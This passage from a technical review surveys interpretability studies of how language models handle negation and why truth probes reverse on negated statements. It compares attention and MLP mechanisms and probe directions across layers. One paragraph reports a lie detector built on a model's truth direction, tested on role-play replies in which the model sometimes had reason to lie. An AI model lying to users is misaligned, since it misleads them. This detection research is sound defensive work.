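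Anthropic's study *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) examines a third role in detail. Its researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and traced which features influenced the answer. Many features near the input and the output were specific to one language. In between, the model used largely the same features for all three languages. Some represented smallness and others the request for an opposite, and together they activated features for largeness. Features that tracked the language of the prompt then helped turn largeness into "large", "grand" or the Chinese equivalent. Anthropic describes these shared features as evidence of a conceptual space that the languages share.

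The researchers tested each part by replacing it. When they replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, the model gave a word similar to "small", in the language of the prompt. When they replaced the features for "small" with those for "hot", it gave the opposite of "hot". Replacing the language features changed the language of the answer. The researchers could thus change the operation, the word it applies to or the language while leaving the other two in place. However, they had to make the synonym features about four times as strong as normal before the model gave a synonym. The experiment therefore shows that such features can control the answer, but not that they do so alone at their usual strength.

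A latent for "opposite" would probably get low scores from Arad and colleagues' method even if the logit lens worked perfectly. People can ask for an opposite in many ways and in many languages, so no list of 20 tokens would cover what activates the latent. Like the copying latents described earlier, it promotes no fixed word, and the text "In my experience," contains no word for it to act on. We would expect low scores on both measures from a latent whose effect depends on other latents.

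Arithmetic in Claude 3.5 Haiku is another example. The prompt "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" should continue with 27. The features that represent 4 + 5 push the model towards writing 9, which would be correct if the sum were the whole problem. When other features indicate that a multiplication remains, the 4 + 5 features also help produce 27. The rest of the prompt therefore determines whether they act as output features or as an intermediate step.

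The output score also covers only the next token, while some features in the middle layers concern words that the model might write much later. The Jacobian lens can detect these features because it also measures effects on later positions. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to count to five and introspect deeply. While the model was writing numbers, the lens showed words such as "thoughts", "halfway" and "done" in the middle layers. It switched to the next token only in the last few layers. The lens's readings were mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the model, so it doesn't help much with the early layers.

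### Reading a concept and writing its name

The Jacobian lens also allows a comparison of the two roles at a single layer without a logit-lens list. Gangloff calls his concept vectors *reading vectors* and uses the Jacobian lens to find each concept's *writing vector*, the direction that most strongly makes the model write the concept's name. For mathematical concepts, the two vectors are nearly perpendicular. At layer 36 of a 64-layer model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, their cosines ranged from −0.08 to 0.09, with a median of 0.01. Two unrelated directions in that model typically have a cosine of about ±0.014.

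For 48 emotions, the average cosine was 0.09, which is still small but makes a large practical difference. A reading vector with a cosine of 0.09 has to be about 11 times as strong as the writing vector to promote the concept's name equally, and one with a cosine of 0.01 has to be 100 times as strong. The text becomes incoherent long before that. When Gangloff added reading vectors at strengths that kept the text coherent, the names of emotions reached a median rank of 20 to 40 among all tokens, while the names of most mathematical concepts stayed in the thousands or tens of thousands.

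He also tested how well the two vectors match at different depths. From a group of 12 concepts, he checked whether the writing vector most similar to a concept's reading vector was the one for its own name. Guessing would succeed 8% of the time. The table gives the success rates for the 64-layer model:

| Concepts | Layer 20 | Layer 40 | Layer 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions | 56% | 76% | 87% |
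| Mathematical concepts with everyday names, such as "ring" | 14% | 32% | 83% |
| Other mathematical concepts | 6% | 19% | 64% |

For mathematics, reading and writing converge only near the last layers, where the model has to turn what it represents into a word. This fits the shift that Arad and colleagues found, although Gangloff used different models and no SAEs. Many of the names have more than one token, and for those he used the first token in place of the whole name. The gap between emotions and mathematics remains when only single-token names are counted, with 78% for emotions and 28% for mathematics at layer 36.

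Gangloff suggests that adding a reading vector can change the output only to the extent that texts about its concept differ from other texts in their likely next words. An emotion affects the tone of a whole text, including its next few words. A mathematical text usually continues with connecting words that would be much the same for any concept. Topic latents may steer well for the same reason that emotion vectors do. If Gangloff is right, adding a mathematical concept vector should have more effect where the next word could name an object or the concept itself. Gangloff has not yet tested this.

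Writing vectors are poor detectors. For example, the writing vector for a mathematical concept detects it only weakly, about a paragraph before the model names it.

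## Negation from the word "not" to the answer

In the amphibian prompt, "not" is at position 5, and the model has to produce a word like "mammal" after position 9. To do so, it has to combine "not" with "amphibian". Several groups have recently investigated which layers combine the two words and what the model represents before and after that step.

### Construction and suppression

Zhou and colleagues, whose study supplied the prompt, describe two ways a model could complete "X that is not Y is". In *construction*, the model builds a vector that represents "not Y" as a whole, which then combines with X to promote correct answers. For "not a gas", this vector might promote "solid" and "liquid". In *suppression*, which doesn't require a vector for "not Y", the model promotes everything that fits X and then lowers the scores of whatever has the property Y. For example, it would promote animals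 in general and lower the scores of frogs and newts.

To find out which of these the models use, the team wrote 81 questions, had GPT-4 add another 81, and put each into four phrasings, which gave 648 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair contains "not", and the other has "indeed" in its place. Each pair has two candidate answers, such as "frog" for the affirmative prompt and "dog" for the negated one. In this example, a model is right on the negated prompt if it gives "dog" a higher logit than "frog".

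Llama-3.1-8B was right on 95.2% of the affirmative prompts but only 50.5% of the negated ones, which is close to chance. Still, replacing "indeed" with "not" raised the correct answer's logit relative to the wrong answer's in 97.4% of pairs. If "frog" leads by 5 points in the affirmative prompt and by 1 in the negated prompt, the model has responded to "not" but still gets the answer wrong. The other five open models in the study, all of similar size, showed the same pattern.

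### The route through Llama-3.1-8B

Zhou and colleagues first looked at the last token of Y, "amphibian" in the example. They searched the residual stream for a direction that separates "not" prompts from "indeed" prompts. They then applied the best one from any layer at all 32 layers, refitting only the cutoff. By layer 4, it classified new prompts almost perfectly, so early attention heads must have brought something about "not" to the position of "amphibian".

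That something may only be a record of which word came before. The probe could even succeed by detecting "indeed". Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) give evidence that models use such information in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*. They averaged the difference in activations between matching negated and affirmative sentences, then added this average to the token activations of a sentence the model had to translate. With English source sentences, adding it at one layer of the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B made the translation negative in 94.9% of cases, and subtracting it removed the negation in 91.0%. In each of three models, a single SAE latent was enough to control polarity in this way.

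The information must then reach the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the answer. To find which layers move it there, Zhou and colleagues restricted attention at the last position to the start-of-text marker and the last token itself, which they call an *attention sink*. A restricted head can't bring in anything from "not" or "amphibian". When they restricted a few neighbouring layers at a time, accuracy on negated prompts dropped sharply when those layers were around layer 14. Patching in attention outputs from the affirmative prompts also pointed to the middle layers.

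They then applied the logit lens to what attention adds at the last position. The promoted tokens included "solid" when Y was "gas" and "inland" when Y was "located near the ocean". The signal at layer 4 was much the same for every prompt, since one direction could detect it in all of them. The output near layer 14 depends on what "not" applies to, so it combines "not" and Y.

MLPs at roughly layers 17 to 25 turn this combination into answers. To find the latents involved, the team calculated how much each SAE latent raises the logit of the correct answer relative to the wrong one, and compared this with the same latent's effect when the prompt is affirmative. The table shows three of the clearest cases.

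| Negated phrase | Promoted by attention in the middle layers | Promoted by a later MLP latent |
|---|---|---|
| not gases at room temperature | solid | "metal", "silver" and a similar word |
| not in Asia | America | places outside Asia, such as "England" and "Paris" |
| not biodegradable | remaining | words to do with waste, such as "plastic" and "litter" |

The late latents behave like output features, and the words they promote have nothing to do with negation itself. Latent 25827 at layer 22, in the first row, might well be active in a text about jewellery. Someone searching the late layers for a latent labelled "negation" could easily miss it.

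### How strong the evidence for construction is

To measure how common the two mechanisms are, Zhou and colleagues recorded the ten tokens most promoted by the attention output of each layer from 10 to 18. A second language model, gpt-oss-120b, judged whether any of them related to "not Y", and found at least one in more than 80% of the examples. When it checked the most suppressed tokens in the same way, it found words related to Y in more than 30%. The team concludes that the model uses both mechanisms, but that construction contributes more.

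The criterion is lenient, because one suitable token out of 90 is enough. In a worked example in the judge's instructions, "Remaining" counts as evidence for "not biodegradable". The two percentages are also hard to compare. Many more words fit "not in Europe" than "in Europe", so a judge would find more evidence of construction even if both mechanisms were equally strong. The team doesn't report how often the judge finds matches in the outputs for unrelated prompts, which would be a useful baseline.

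However, the number of matches peaks at layer 14, where blocking attention also does the most damage. Lenient judging alone would not produce a peak there. Attention near layer 14 therefore probably delivers information specific to "not Y", though possibly for well under 80% of prompts.

The evidence for the MLP step is weaker. The team inspected about 20 prompts, with around 50 latents for each, and found interpretable latents that promote the answer for only 8 prompts, 13 latents in all. For the other prompts, either the latents were not interpretable or the effect came from the part of the MLP output that the SAE failed to reconstruct. The team also selected latents that raise the correct answer's logit, so it is unsurprising that the interpretable ones promote suitable words.

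### Late attention that favours the wrong answer

The model appears to represent "not Y" by layer 14, yet it gets half of the negated prompts wrong. Zhou and colleagues attribute many of the errors to *shortcut* attention heads in slightly later layers. These heads respond to the association between "amphibian" and "frog" and promote "frog" whether or not the sentence is negated. Blocking attention around layer 17 improved accuracy on negated prompts.

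Applying the attention sink to every layer from 17 onwards gave the largest improvement, raising accuracy from 50.5% to 67.8%, or about 112 more correct answers out of 648. The other models also improved, to between 64.2% and 68.7%. These figures are slightly inflated because the team chose the best starting layer for each model on the same prompts. About a third of the answers were still wrong, so late attention can't be the only cause of failure.

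The team also tested versions of OLMo 2 saved at different points in its training. Accuracy on negated prompts fell steeply at first, then partly recovered. This suggests that the model first learns to associate a category with its members and only later learns to counteract that association.

### Negated questions about facts

In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?", to which any city except Madrid is an acceptable answer. They tested eight models, including the recent GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. The models still gave the original answer, such as "Madrid", for 37% to 71% of the questions they had answered correctly without the negation.

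The team traced the successful cases in the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 12B, which has 48 layers. They patched the attention from one group of words to another and measured how much of the effect of negation this undid:

| Attention path | Layers with the largest effect | Share of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| From the negation to the words that set the kind of answer ("the capital of") | 8 to 11 | 15.1% |
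| From those words to the last position | 22 to 25 | 21.9% |
| From the negation straight to the last position | not given | 1.3% |

Negation therefore seems to reach the end of the prompt through the words it modifies, as in Llama-3.1-8B. It also arrives at a similar relative depth, near or slightly before the middle of the model. *How Language Models Compute Negation*, a study of Gemma-3 and Qwen3 models, describes the same order of events and finds no separate mechanism that flips the answer at the end.

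The signal at the last position looks less like construction, however. At layer 22, negation changed the residual stream there in much the same way for every question, and the changes had an average cosine similarity of 0.853 with their mean. Subtracting this mean change around layer 25 restored the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases. Yoon and colleagues conclude that the last position receives a general signal that the question is negated, and that later components use this signal to select an alternative answer.

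Among those components, some heads attend less to "Spain", which weakens retrieval of "Madrid". Others attend more to "the capital of", which supports cities in general. A group of MLP neurons supports particular cities, such as "Paris". These neurons support similar candidates whatever the original answer was, so the model doesn't derive the alternative from the answer it has to exclude. When the model's usual alternative is the original answer, it repeats that answer more often.

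This also explains the errors without a separate shortcut, because the correction was present but too weak. In successful cases, one head in layer 31 reduced its attention to words like "Spain" from 36.3% to 8.6%. When the model repeated itself, the same head's attention to these words fell only from 38.1% to 17.2%.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. A cosine of 0.853 leaves about 27% of the squared length of a typical change outside the shared direction, which is large enough to encode something as specific as "solid". The tasks also differ. "Not a gas" leaves few possibilities, so a model can represent them together, but no concept corresponds to all the cities that are not the capital of Spain.

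The effect also depends on the model. In the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, subtracting the mean change at layer 24 had almost no effect, and the intervention worked best at layer 13, close to the layer that Zhou and colleagues identified.

One result suggests that, for these factual questions, suppressing the original answer matters more than promoting an alternative. Yoon and colleagues doubled the change that negation causes in 256 selected MLP neurons that seem to promote an alternative. On average, this made the original answer almost 4,000 times less likely. It also made the alternative about three times less likely.

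### From two polarities to one comparison

The studies so far look for negation in the words that the model promotes. Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026), in *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, instead apply the causal-variable test to Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini. The model reads one or three assumptions and a claim, then answers T if the claim must be true, F if it must be false and U if it cannot tell. For example:

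- Assumption: "John did not visit PlaceA."
- Claim: "John visited PlaceA."

The answer is F. The assumption has negative polarity and the claim has positive polarity, but neither fact settles the answer alone. What matters is whether the two agree, which Doan and colleagues call *relative polarity*. If the claim were about PlaceB, the polarities would not matter and the answer would be U. With polarities written as +1 and −1, the full hypothesis is:

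```
relative polarity = assumption polarity × claim polarity
match             = 1 if both sentences describe the same event, otherwise 0
result            = match × relative polarity

+1 gives T        −1 gives F        0 gives U
```

Both models passed a test of whether they could do the task at all. Llama-3.1-8B failed it, answering T almost every time, so these results can't be combined with the earlier ones to describe a single model.

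To locate a variable, the team uses *interchange interventions*, a form of patching that copies only part of the activations from a source prompt into the run on a base prompt. An automatic search chooses this part, a 64-dimensional subspace, so that copying it has the effect the hypothesis predicts for that variable. The model's weights stay fixed.

Identifying the variable requires several sources, because the part copied from a single source might carry something else that would change the answer in the same way. The base is the John example, whose answer is F. Source 1 reverses both sentences ("John visited PlaceA", "John did not visit PlaceA"), so its answer is also F. Source 2 makes both sentences affirmative, so its answer is T. The table gives the answer that the base run should produce after the copy.

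| If the copied part carries | Copying from source 1 | Copying from source 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The claim's polarity | T | F |
| The assumption's polarity | T | T |
| Relative polarity | F | T |
| The source's answer | F | T |

Source 1 separates both individual polarities from relative polarity, and source 2 separates the claim's polarity from the assumption's. Doan and colleagues also use additional sources. They score each subspace by its lowest success rate on any of the main controls, so a high score means the subspace had a high success rate on all of them.

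They searched every second layer at two tokens, the last token of the claim and the token just before the answer. These are the scores for Qwen3-8B at the best layer for each, with the layer in brackets:

| Variable | End of the claim | Answer token |
|---|---|---|
| Claim's polarity | 88.1% (14) | 13.3% (22) |
| Assumption's polarity | 70.2% (16) | 15.3% (22) |
| Same event or not | 90.7% (16) | 62.9% (22) |
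| Relative polarity | 99.9% (18) | 99.3% (24) |

Scrambling the subspace that the search found for the claim's polarity at the answer token lowered accuracy by 37.5 percentage points more than scrambling a random subspace of the same size. The model must therefore use something in this subspace, but it is not reliably the claim's polarity. If the subspace carried relative polarity or the answer, it would fail on sources like source 1, which could explain a score as low as 13.3%. In Phi-4 Mini, the score fell less, from 77.0% to 52.4%, while the score for relative polarity again stayed above 99%.

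Relative polarity also no longer depends on the word "not". The team found the subspace for relative polarity using only sentences with "did not", but it worked in at least 98.3% of cases when they copied it from those sentences into ones with other forms of negation, such as "never", "failed to" and "it is not the case that".

### Where the comparison breaks down

Relative polarity is defined even for sentences about different events. "John did not visit PlaceB" and "John visited PlaceA" have opposite polarities, although this difference doesn't affect the answer. If the subspace represented relative polarity in general, copying its value from such a pair into the original John example should leave the answer at F, because the polarities are opposite in both examples.

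When the mismatched source had the same relative polarity as the base, Qwen3-8B kept the base answer in only 11.0% of cases at the end of the claim and 0.1% at the answer token. When the source had the opposite relative polarity, the answer reversed as predicted in 99.9% of cases. So copying from a mismatched source changed the answer almost regardless of the relative polarity it was supposed to carry.

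The search may have caused part of this. Its training included mismatched sources with the opposite relative polarity but none with the same one, so a subspace that always reversed the answer would have done well. Doan and colleagues therefore don't rule out that another subspace would work for both matching and mismatched events. It is also possible that the model never computes relative polarity when the events differ, since it doesn't need it.

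The team warns that even for matching events, relative polarity can't be told apart from a decision between true and false. The last two rows of the table of sources are unavoidably identical, because in this task the sentences agree exactly when the answer is T. A score above 99% at the answer token might therefore only show that the model has chosen its answer by then. Truth probes have a related problem with negated sentences.

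A test on natural sentences fits this reading. The team copied the same subspaces between sentence pairs from MNLI, a large collection of ordinary English text. In Qwen3-8B, copying the opposite relative polarity at the answer token reversed the balance between T and F in 91.4% of cases, compared with only 41.4% at the end of the claim. A decision between T and F is the same for any pair of sentences, so we expect it to transfer well. The subspace at the end of the claim seems more closely tied to the artificial sentences the team used to find it.

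The individual polarities don't have this ambiguity, because the controls separate them from the answer. The best-supported result is therefore that Qwen3-8B represents the claim's polarity at the end of the claim but relies on something else at the answer token.

### A disputed score in GPT-2

Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, attribute negation in the 12-layer GPT-2 small to a few attention heads in layers 4 to 6. They compare how likely the same target word is after an affirmative and a negated beginning:

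```
score = log P(target | affirmative beginning) − log P(target | negated beginning)
```

They count a positive score as a failure, but whether it is one depends on the target word. Given the beginnings "The capital of France is" and "The capital of France is not", a model that handles negation should make the target "Paris" less likely after the second, giving a positive score. A positive score would indicate a failure only for a target such as "Rome", which correctly completes the negated sentence.

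For sentences about capitals, every score was positive, with an average of 2.04, so the target was typically almost eight times as likely after the affirmative beginning. Al Mofael and colleagues report this as a failure rate of 100%. They don't list the target words, but if the targets were the actual capitals, GPT-2 changed their probability in the right direction every time.

The same problem affects their interventions, which used sentences about abilities. Switching off the selected heads raised the score. The team interprets this as weaker sensitivity to negation, but with targets like "Paris" it would mean greater sensitivity. Inserting the heads' activations from the affirmative beginning raised the score further, which is also hard to explain. If this had made the model treat the negated beginning as affirmative, the two probabilities should have become more alike, and the score,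 which already averaged 0.96 for these sentences, should have moved towards 0.

On xNot360, an outside dataset, the effect was reversed. Switching off the heads lowered the average score from 0.762 to 0.755, and inserting the affirmative activations raised it to 0.764. Nguyen, Goebel and colleagues built the dataset's 360 sentence pairs from templates, and the sentences negate each other in only 180 of them (*A negation detection assessment of GPTs*, 2023). Al Mofael and colleagues describe all 360 as naturally occurring pairs of affirmative and negated sentences. Unless they removed the other 180 pairs, a change of 0.007 is little evidence about negation.

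Switching off random heads had no clear effect, so the selected heads probably influence how a negation changes GPT-2's predictions, though it is unclear whether they help or hinder. Layers 4 to 6 are not the only candidates. *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2*, which studies whether the model treats a text as positive or negative in tone, finds that negation takes effect mainly in layers 8 to 11. The relevant layers may depend on the task as well as the model.

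### Depth and position change together

In the clearest cases of negation, one variable replaces another, rather than a single feature persisting and gradually changing its meaning. Llama-3.1-8B first represents the presence of "not", then something like "solid", which also depends on "gas", and then "metal", which also depends on the rest of the question. Qwen3-8B first represents the polarities of two sentences, then a comparison between them or the answer itself.

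It is less certain that depth separates the two variables, because the later one was usually found at a later token as well as a later layer. Zhou and colleagues read "not" at the position of Y and "solid" at the end of the prompt. In Qwen3-8B, the score of 88.1% comes from layer 14 at the end of the claim, and the score of 13.3% from layer 22 at the answer token. The model may never have copied the claim's polarity to the answer token. If it compares the sentences at the end of the claim, attention only has to pass on the result.

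An early variable can also remain in place while a later one appears elsewhere. In Llama-3.1-8B, the activations at the position of Y still separated "not" from "indeed" at layer 11, after the signal first became readable at layer 4. Someone who looked only at the last position might conclude that the record of "not" had disappeared.

To separate the two factors, researchers would have to test each variable at every combination of layer and token. Doan and colleagues' results allow a limited comparison of this kind. At the end of the claim in Qwen3-8B, the score for the claim's polarity peaks at layer 14, the score for whether the events match at layer 16, and the score for relative polarity at layer 18. We would expect this order if the model computes the later variables from the earlier ones. But the team tested only every second layer, so each gap is the smallest they could have detected.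 A peak also doesn't show when a variable stops being available.

None of these studies follows a single latent whose meaning flips between layers. Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues steer with one latent per model, at one chosen layer. Tariq, Cong and colleagues come closer to linking layers in *Decoding Logical Negation in Large Language Models*. They find latents at layer 10 of Gemma-2-27B that are active on "no", "never", "fail" and "un-", and report that removing features in early layers weakens later representations by about 40%. This shows that later representations depend on earlier ones, but not that both are the same feature.

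Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of latents, lists two latents in GPT-2 small with nearly the same label. One, in the layer-5 attention output, is labelled "negation or denial phrases". The other, in the residual stream entering layer 7, is labelled "phrases indicating negation or contradiction". The latents come from separate dictionaries for different parts of the model, so the similar labels don't show that they have the same role.

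## Truth probes that reverse on negated sentences

To judge the statement "The city of Paris is not in France", a model has to combine a fact with the word "not". Truth probes use a model's activations to separate true statements from false ones. Two probes from layers a few apart in the same model can work equally well on statements without "not". On negated statements, however, the later probe can be correct while the earlier one labels nearly all the true statements false and nearly all the false ones true.

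### From one truth direction to two

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network to recognise true statements from a language model's activations, using only affirmative statements. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested this probe and a method by Burns and colleagues that needs no labels. They used LLaMA 30B, according to their summary, *Still no lie detector for LLMs*. Both methods failed to generalise in basic ways, and Azaria and Mitchell's probe failed on statements containing "not". They concluded that the probe had learned something that correlates with truth in the training statements but not in general.

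Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, looked for a more general signal in the LLaMA-2 models. They used short, uncontroversial statements built from fixed templates, such as "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine", and read the activations at the full stop. In the larger models, a single direction separated true from false statements on many topics. They preferred to find this direction by subtracting the average activation on false statements from the average on true ones. A probe trained only on affirmative statements still failed on negated ones, but a probe trained on both kinds also worked on negated statements about other topics.

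They then added the direction to the model's activations for false translations, such as a claim that a Spanish word means something it doesn't. In LLaMA-2-13B, this moved the model's verdict 85% of the way to its usual verdict on true translations. A direction derived from affirmative statements alone moved it 77% of the way. The translations were all affirmative, so the experiment shows that both directions influence the answer, but it doesn't show that either also represents truth in negated statements.

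Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, used two directions to explain why truth probes fail on negated statements. The *general truth direction* points from false to true for every statement. The *polarity-dependent direction* does so only for affirmative statements, and with negated ones it runs the opposite way, from true to false. A probe trained only on affirmative statements picks up a mixture of the two. They worked mainly with the instruction-tuned LLaMA3-8B and found the same structure in Gemma-7B, LLaMA2-13B and the base version of LLaMA3-8B.

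This distinction is useful for detecting lies. Bürger and colleagues built a lie detector on the general direction and tested it on replies from role-play scenarios in which the model sometimes had a reason to lie. It classified 95% of the clear-cut replies correctly, compared with 79% for an ordinary linear probe.

### Two directions from four averages

Both directions follow from the average activations on four classes of statement. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, writes them out this way, and with equal numbers of statements in each class the result matches the fit that Bürger and colleagues use:

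```
AT, AF = average activation on true and on false affirmative statements
NT, NF = average activation on true and on false negated statements

t_A = AT − AF        t_N = NT − NF

general truth direction         t_G = (t_A + t_N) / 4
polarity-dependent direction    t_P = (t_A − t_N) / 4
```

Here t_A is the direction that someone would find from affirmative statements alone, and the 4 only sets the scale.

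The name "polarity-dependent" is easy to misread, because t_P does not represent polarity. Suppose that *match* is +1 if the city really is in the country named and −1 if it isn't, and that truth and polarity are also +1 or −1. Then

```
truth = match × polarity        and therefore        match = truth × polarity
```

In the model of Bürger and colleagues, an activation's component along t_P is proportional to truth × polarity. The component has the same sign for "Paris is in France" (true) and "Paris is not in France" (false), because both pair Paris with the correct country and they differ in both truth and polarity. Bürger and colleagues also fit a third direction for polarity, which points from negated to affirmative statements.

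An invented two-coordinate example shows what can happen over the layers. The first coordinate represents general truth, and the second represents polarity-dependent truth.

| Stage | AT | AF | NT | NF | t_A | Score of NT along t_A | Score of NF along t_A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | (0, −1) | (0, 1) | (0, 2) | −2 | 2 |
| Middle | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) | (2, 2) | 0 | 0 |
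| Late | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (2, 0) | 2 | −2 |

A probe along t_A separates the affirmative statements perfectly at every stage. On negated statements it is exactly wrong at the early stage, at chance in the middle and right at the late stage. In general, the gap between its average scores for true and false negated statements is

```
t_A · t_N = 4 ( ‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖² )
```

so the probe reverses when t_P is longer than t_G.

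The result also depends on which statements the probe is trained on. At the early stage, a probe trained only on negated statements would find (0, −2) and also classify them perfectly, even though the activations encode only the match, because a negated statement is true when there is a mismatch. A researcher can test whether the activations encode truth itself by training one probe on affirmative and negated statements together. This probe fails at the early stage, where true and false statements have the same average activation, but succeeds at the middle stage by using only the first coordinate.

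### The reversal in Llama-3.1-8B

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a separate probe at each of the 32 layers of the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the probe ranks every false statement above every true one.

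The probes trained on affirmative statements about cities were almost perfect on new statements of the same kind from layer 4 onwards. On the negated versions, their AUROC was close to 0 from layer 4 to layer 10, but probes of the same kind classified negated statements well in the middle layers.

Poulis and colleagues also measured how much of the truth-related variation in the activations lies along each of the two directions:

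| Layer | Polarity-dependent direction | General truth direction |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 0.38 | about 0.1 |
| 12 | about 0.33 | about 0.33 |
| 16 | declining | larger of the two |

These shares fit the formula above. If they are roughly proportional to the squared lengths of t_P and t_G, the affirmative probe should reverse on negated sentences at layer 7, be near chance at layer 12 and be correct by layer 16. At layer 7, about half of the truth-related variation lies along neither direction. Part of this remainder may be topic-specific, since Bürger and colleagues could still separate true from false statements about cities after removing both directions from the activations.

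The share for t_P also falls if later layers add more information about truth, so a falling share does not mean that the model erases the match.

Bürger and colleagues had studied layer 12 in the closely related LLaMA3-8B. Poulis and colleagues therefore regard the two-directional structure as a transitional stage in the computation, not a universal property of how models represent truth. The choice of layer 12 may not be a coincidence, because Bürger and colleagues picked the layer where true and false statements were furthest apart relative to the spread within each group. A layer where both directions are strong is likely to meet that criterion.

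*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) also tests transfer from affirmative to negated statements at one selected layer per model, and counts any AUROC above 0.5 as success. By that standard, Llama-3.1-8B would fail at layer 7 and pass at layer 16.

Direction drift alone also can't explain the reversal. Between layers 7 and 16, t_A and t_N go from roughly opposite to roughly aligned, whereas a shared rotation would keep the angle between them the same. Poulis and colleagues also read every layer at the final full stop, while in much of the evidence on how models compute negation, token position changes along with depth. The model could still combine "not" with the fact at an earlier token and bring the result to the full stop afterwards, so truth may become readable there in a later layer than the one where the model works it out.

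### The same sequence in other models

Marks and Tegmark had already seen this sequence in LLaMA-2-13B. They plotted the activations for city statements and their negations at several layers, along the two directions of greatest variation. In early layers, the direction from false to true for the city statements was opposite to the one for their negations. The two directions then became perpendicular, were still perpendicular at layer 12, and finally lined up. This matches the invented example, although the evidence comes from plots rather than a probe tested at every layer.

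In Qwen2.5-1.5B, Vicidomini picked layer 14, halfway through the model, because a truth direction worked well there on affirmative statements. That direction's AUROC was 0.981 on affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones, but the general truth direction at the same layer reached 0.954 on negated statements. A reversed probe therefore shows only that the match is the stronger signal, not that the model hasn't yet computed whether the statement is true. Choosing a layer using only affirmative statements can favour one where the probe reverses on negated statements.

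Poulis and colleagues also ran their tests on instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They report strong transfer among simple, negated and combined statements about cities in every model. The layer numbers and shares given above are for Llama-3.1-8B only.

### What the early probe reads

Poulis and colleagues suggest that the early probes mainly capture the polarity of a sentence, but taken literally, this can't be right. The probes were trained only on affirmative statements, so polarity could not have helped them tell true from false. A probe that detected only polarity would be at chance on affirmative statements, whereas these probes are near perfect.

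The match between city and country is a better candidate. Marks and Tegmark had proposed a similar feature for "close association", such as that between Beijing and China. Such a feature agrees with truth in affirmative statements and disagrees with it in negated ones, which would explain an AUROC near 0 on the negated statements. It would also explain why the signal appears as early as layer 4, since the association doesn't depend on "not". Zhou and colleagues, whose study supplied the amphibian prompt, likewise found attention heads that promote "frog" after "amphibian" whether or not the sentence is negated.

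A third possibility is that the probe detects how predictable the text is. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B gives "France" the highest probability of any country, just as it would without the "not". The correlation between truth and the log probability of the text was 0.85 for affirmative city statements and −0.63 for negated ones. A feature for predictable text would therefore reverse on negated statements in almost the same way as a feature for matching pairs.

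To test this explanation, Marks and Tegmark trained probes to separate likely from unlikely endings in text that states no facts. These probes detected truth poorly overall, and did worse than chance where truth and probability are negatively correlated. The models' truth directions therefore capture more than how probable the text is. But the test used the early-middle to middle layers, where Marks and Tegmark had located truth, so predictability may still contribute to what probes detect in the earliest layers.

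The reversal can also occur without the word "not". Marks and Tegmark compared statements like "Fifty-one is larger than sixty-seven" with ones that say "smaller" instead. In LLaMA-2-13B, true and false statements separated along opposite directions for the two wordings, as if the activations recorded which number is larger rather than whether the statement is correct. In LLaMA-2-70B, they separated along a common direction. Bürger and colleagues found that at layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B, the general truth direction alone separated true from false statements for both wordings, while the separation for statements about cities still depended on whether they were negated. The layer at which the general direction is enough can therefore differ between kinds of statements.

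Of the kinds of change described earlier, the most likely here is that a new variable replaces an old one. The early direction represents whether two things belong together, and the later one represents whether the statement about them is correct. The affirmative statements used to train the probes don't distinguish these two properties, so either probe could be called a "truth" probe on those statements.

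### Truth that takes more work to establish

If the later direction represents correctness, it should appear later for statements that take more steps to check. Poulis and colleagues tested this with nine tasks:

| Type of statement | Example | When a truth direction appears |
|---|---|---|
| One or two facts, with or without "not" | "The city of Paris is not in Australia." | early to middle layers |
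| Counting over two cities | "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille." | early to middle layers |
| Counting over five or six cities | "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." | late |
| Arithmetic with one to three operations | "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48." | late |

The two-city task seems to be an exception, but a model can solve it without counting, by checking whether both cities are in the country. When Poulis and colleagues lengthened the list to three cities, the probe performed worse, and adding more cities made little difference. For single-operation sums, the AUROC was about 0.65 at layer 12, where true and false statements about cities were already easy to separate. By layer 25, a probe separated correct from incorrect sums well.

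The late direction is also partly shared between subjects. At layer 25, a probe trained on sums with one operation classified simple, negated and combined statements about cities with an average AUROC of 0.96. The sums contain no cities or countries, so the probe cannot be relying on geographical associations. This result and the correct results on negated statements are good evidence that the later layers contain something closer to truth in general.

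However, it does not extend to every kind of statement. A probe trained on counting over two cities reached only 0.57 on counting over five, while one trained directly on five reached 0.82. Probes trained on one arithmetic operation also did much worse on two, and worse still on three. The harder statements are also longer, and Poulis and colleagues acknowledge that length may explain some of the difference.

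### The wrong sign at two-thirds depth

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, found two models in which a truth probe from the second half of the model is unreliable on negated sentences, contrary to what the results so far suggest. The study compares base models, which are trained only to predict text, with post-trained versions. Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example conversations.

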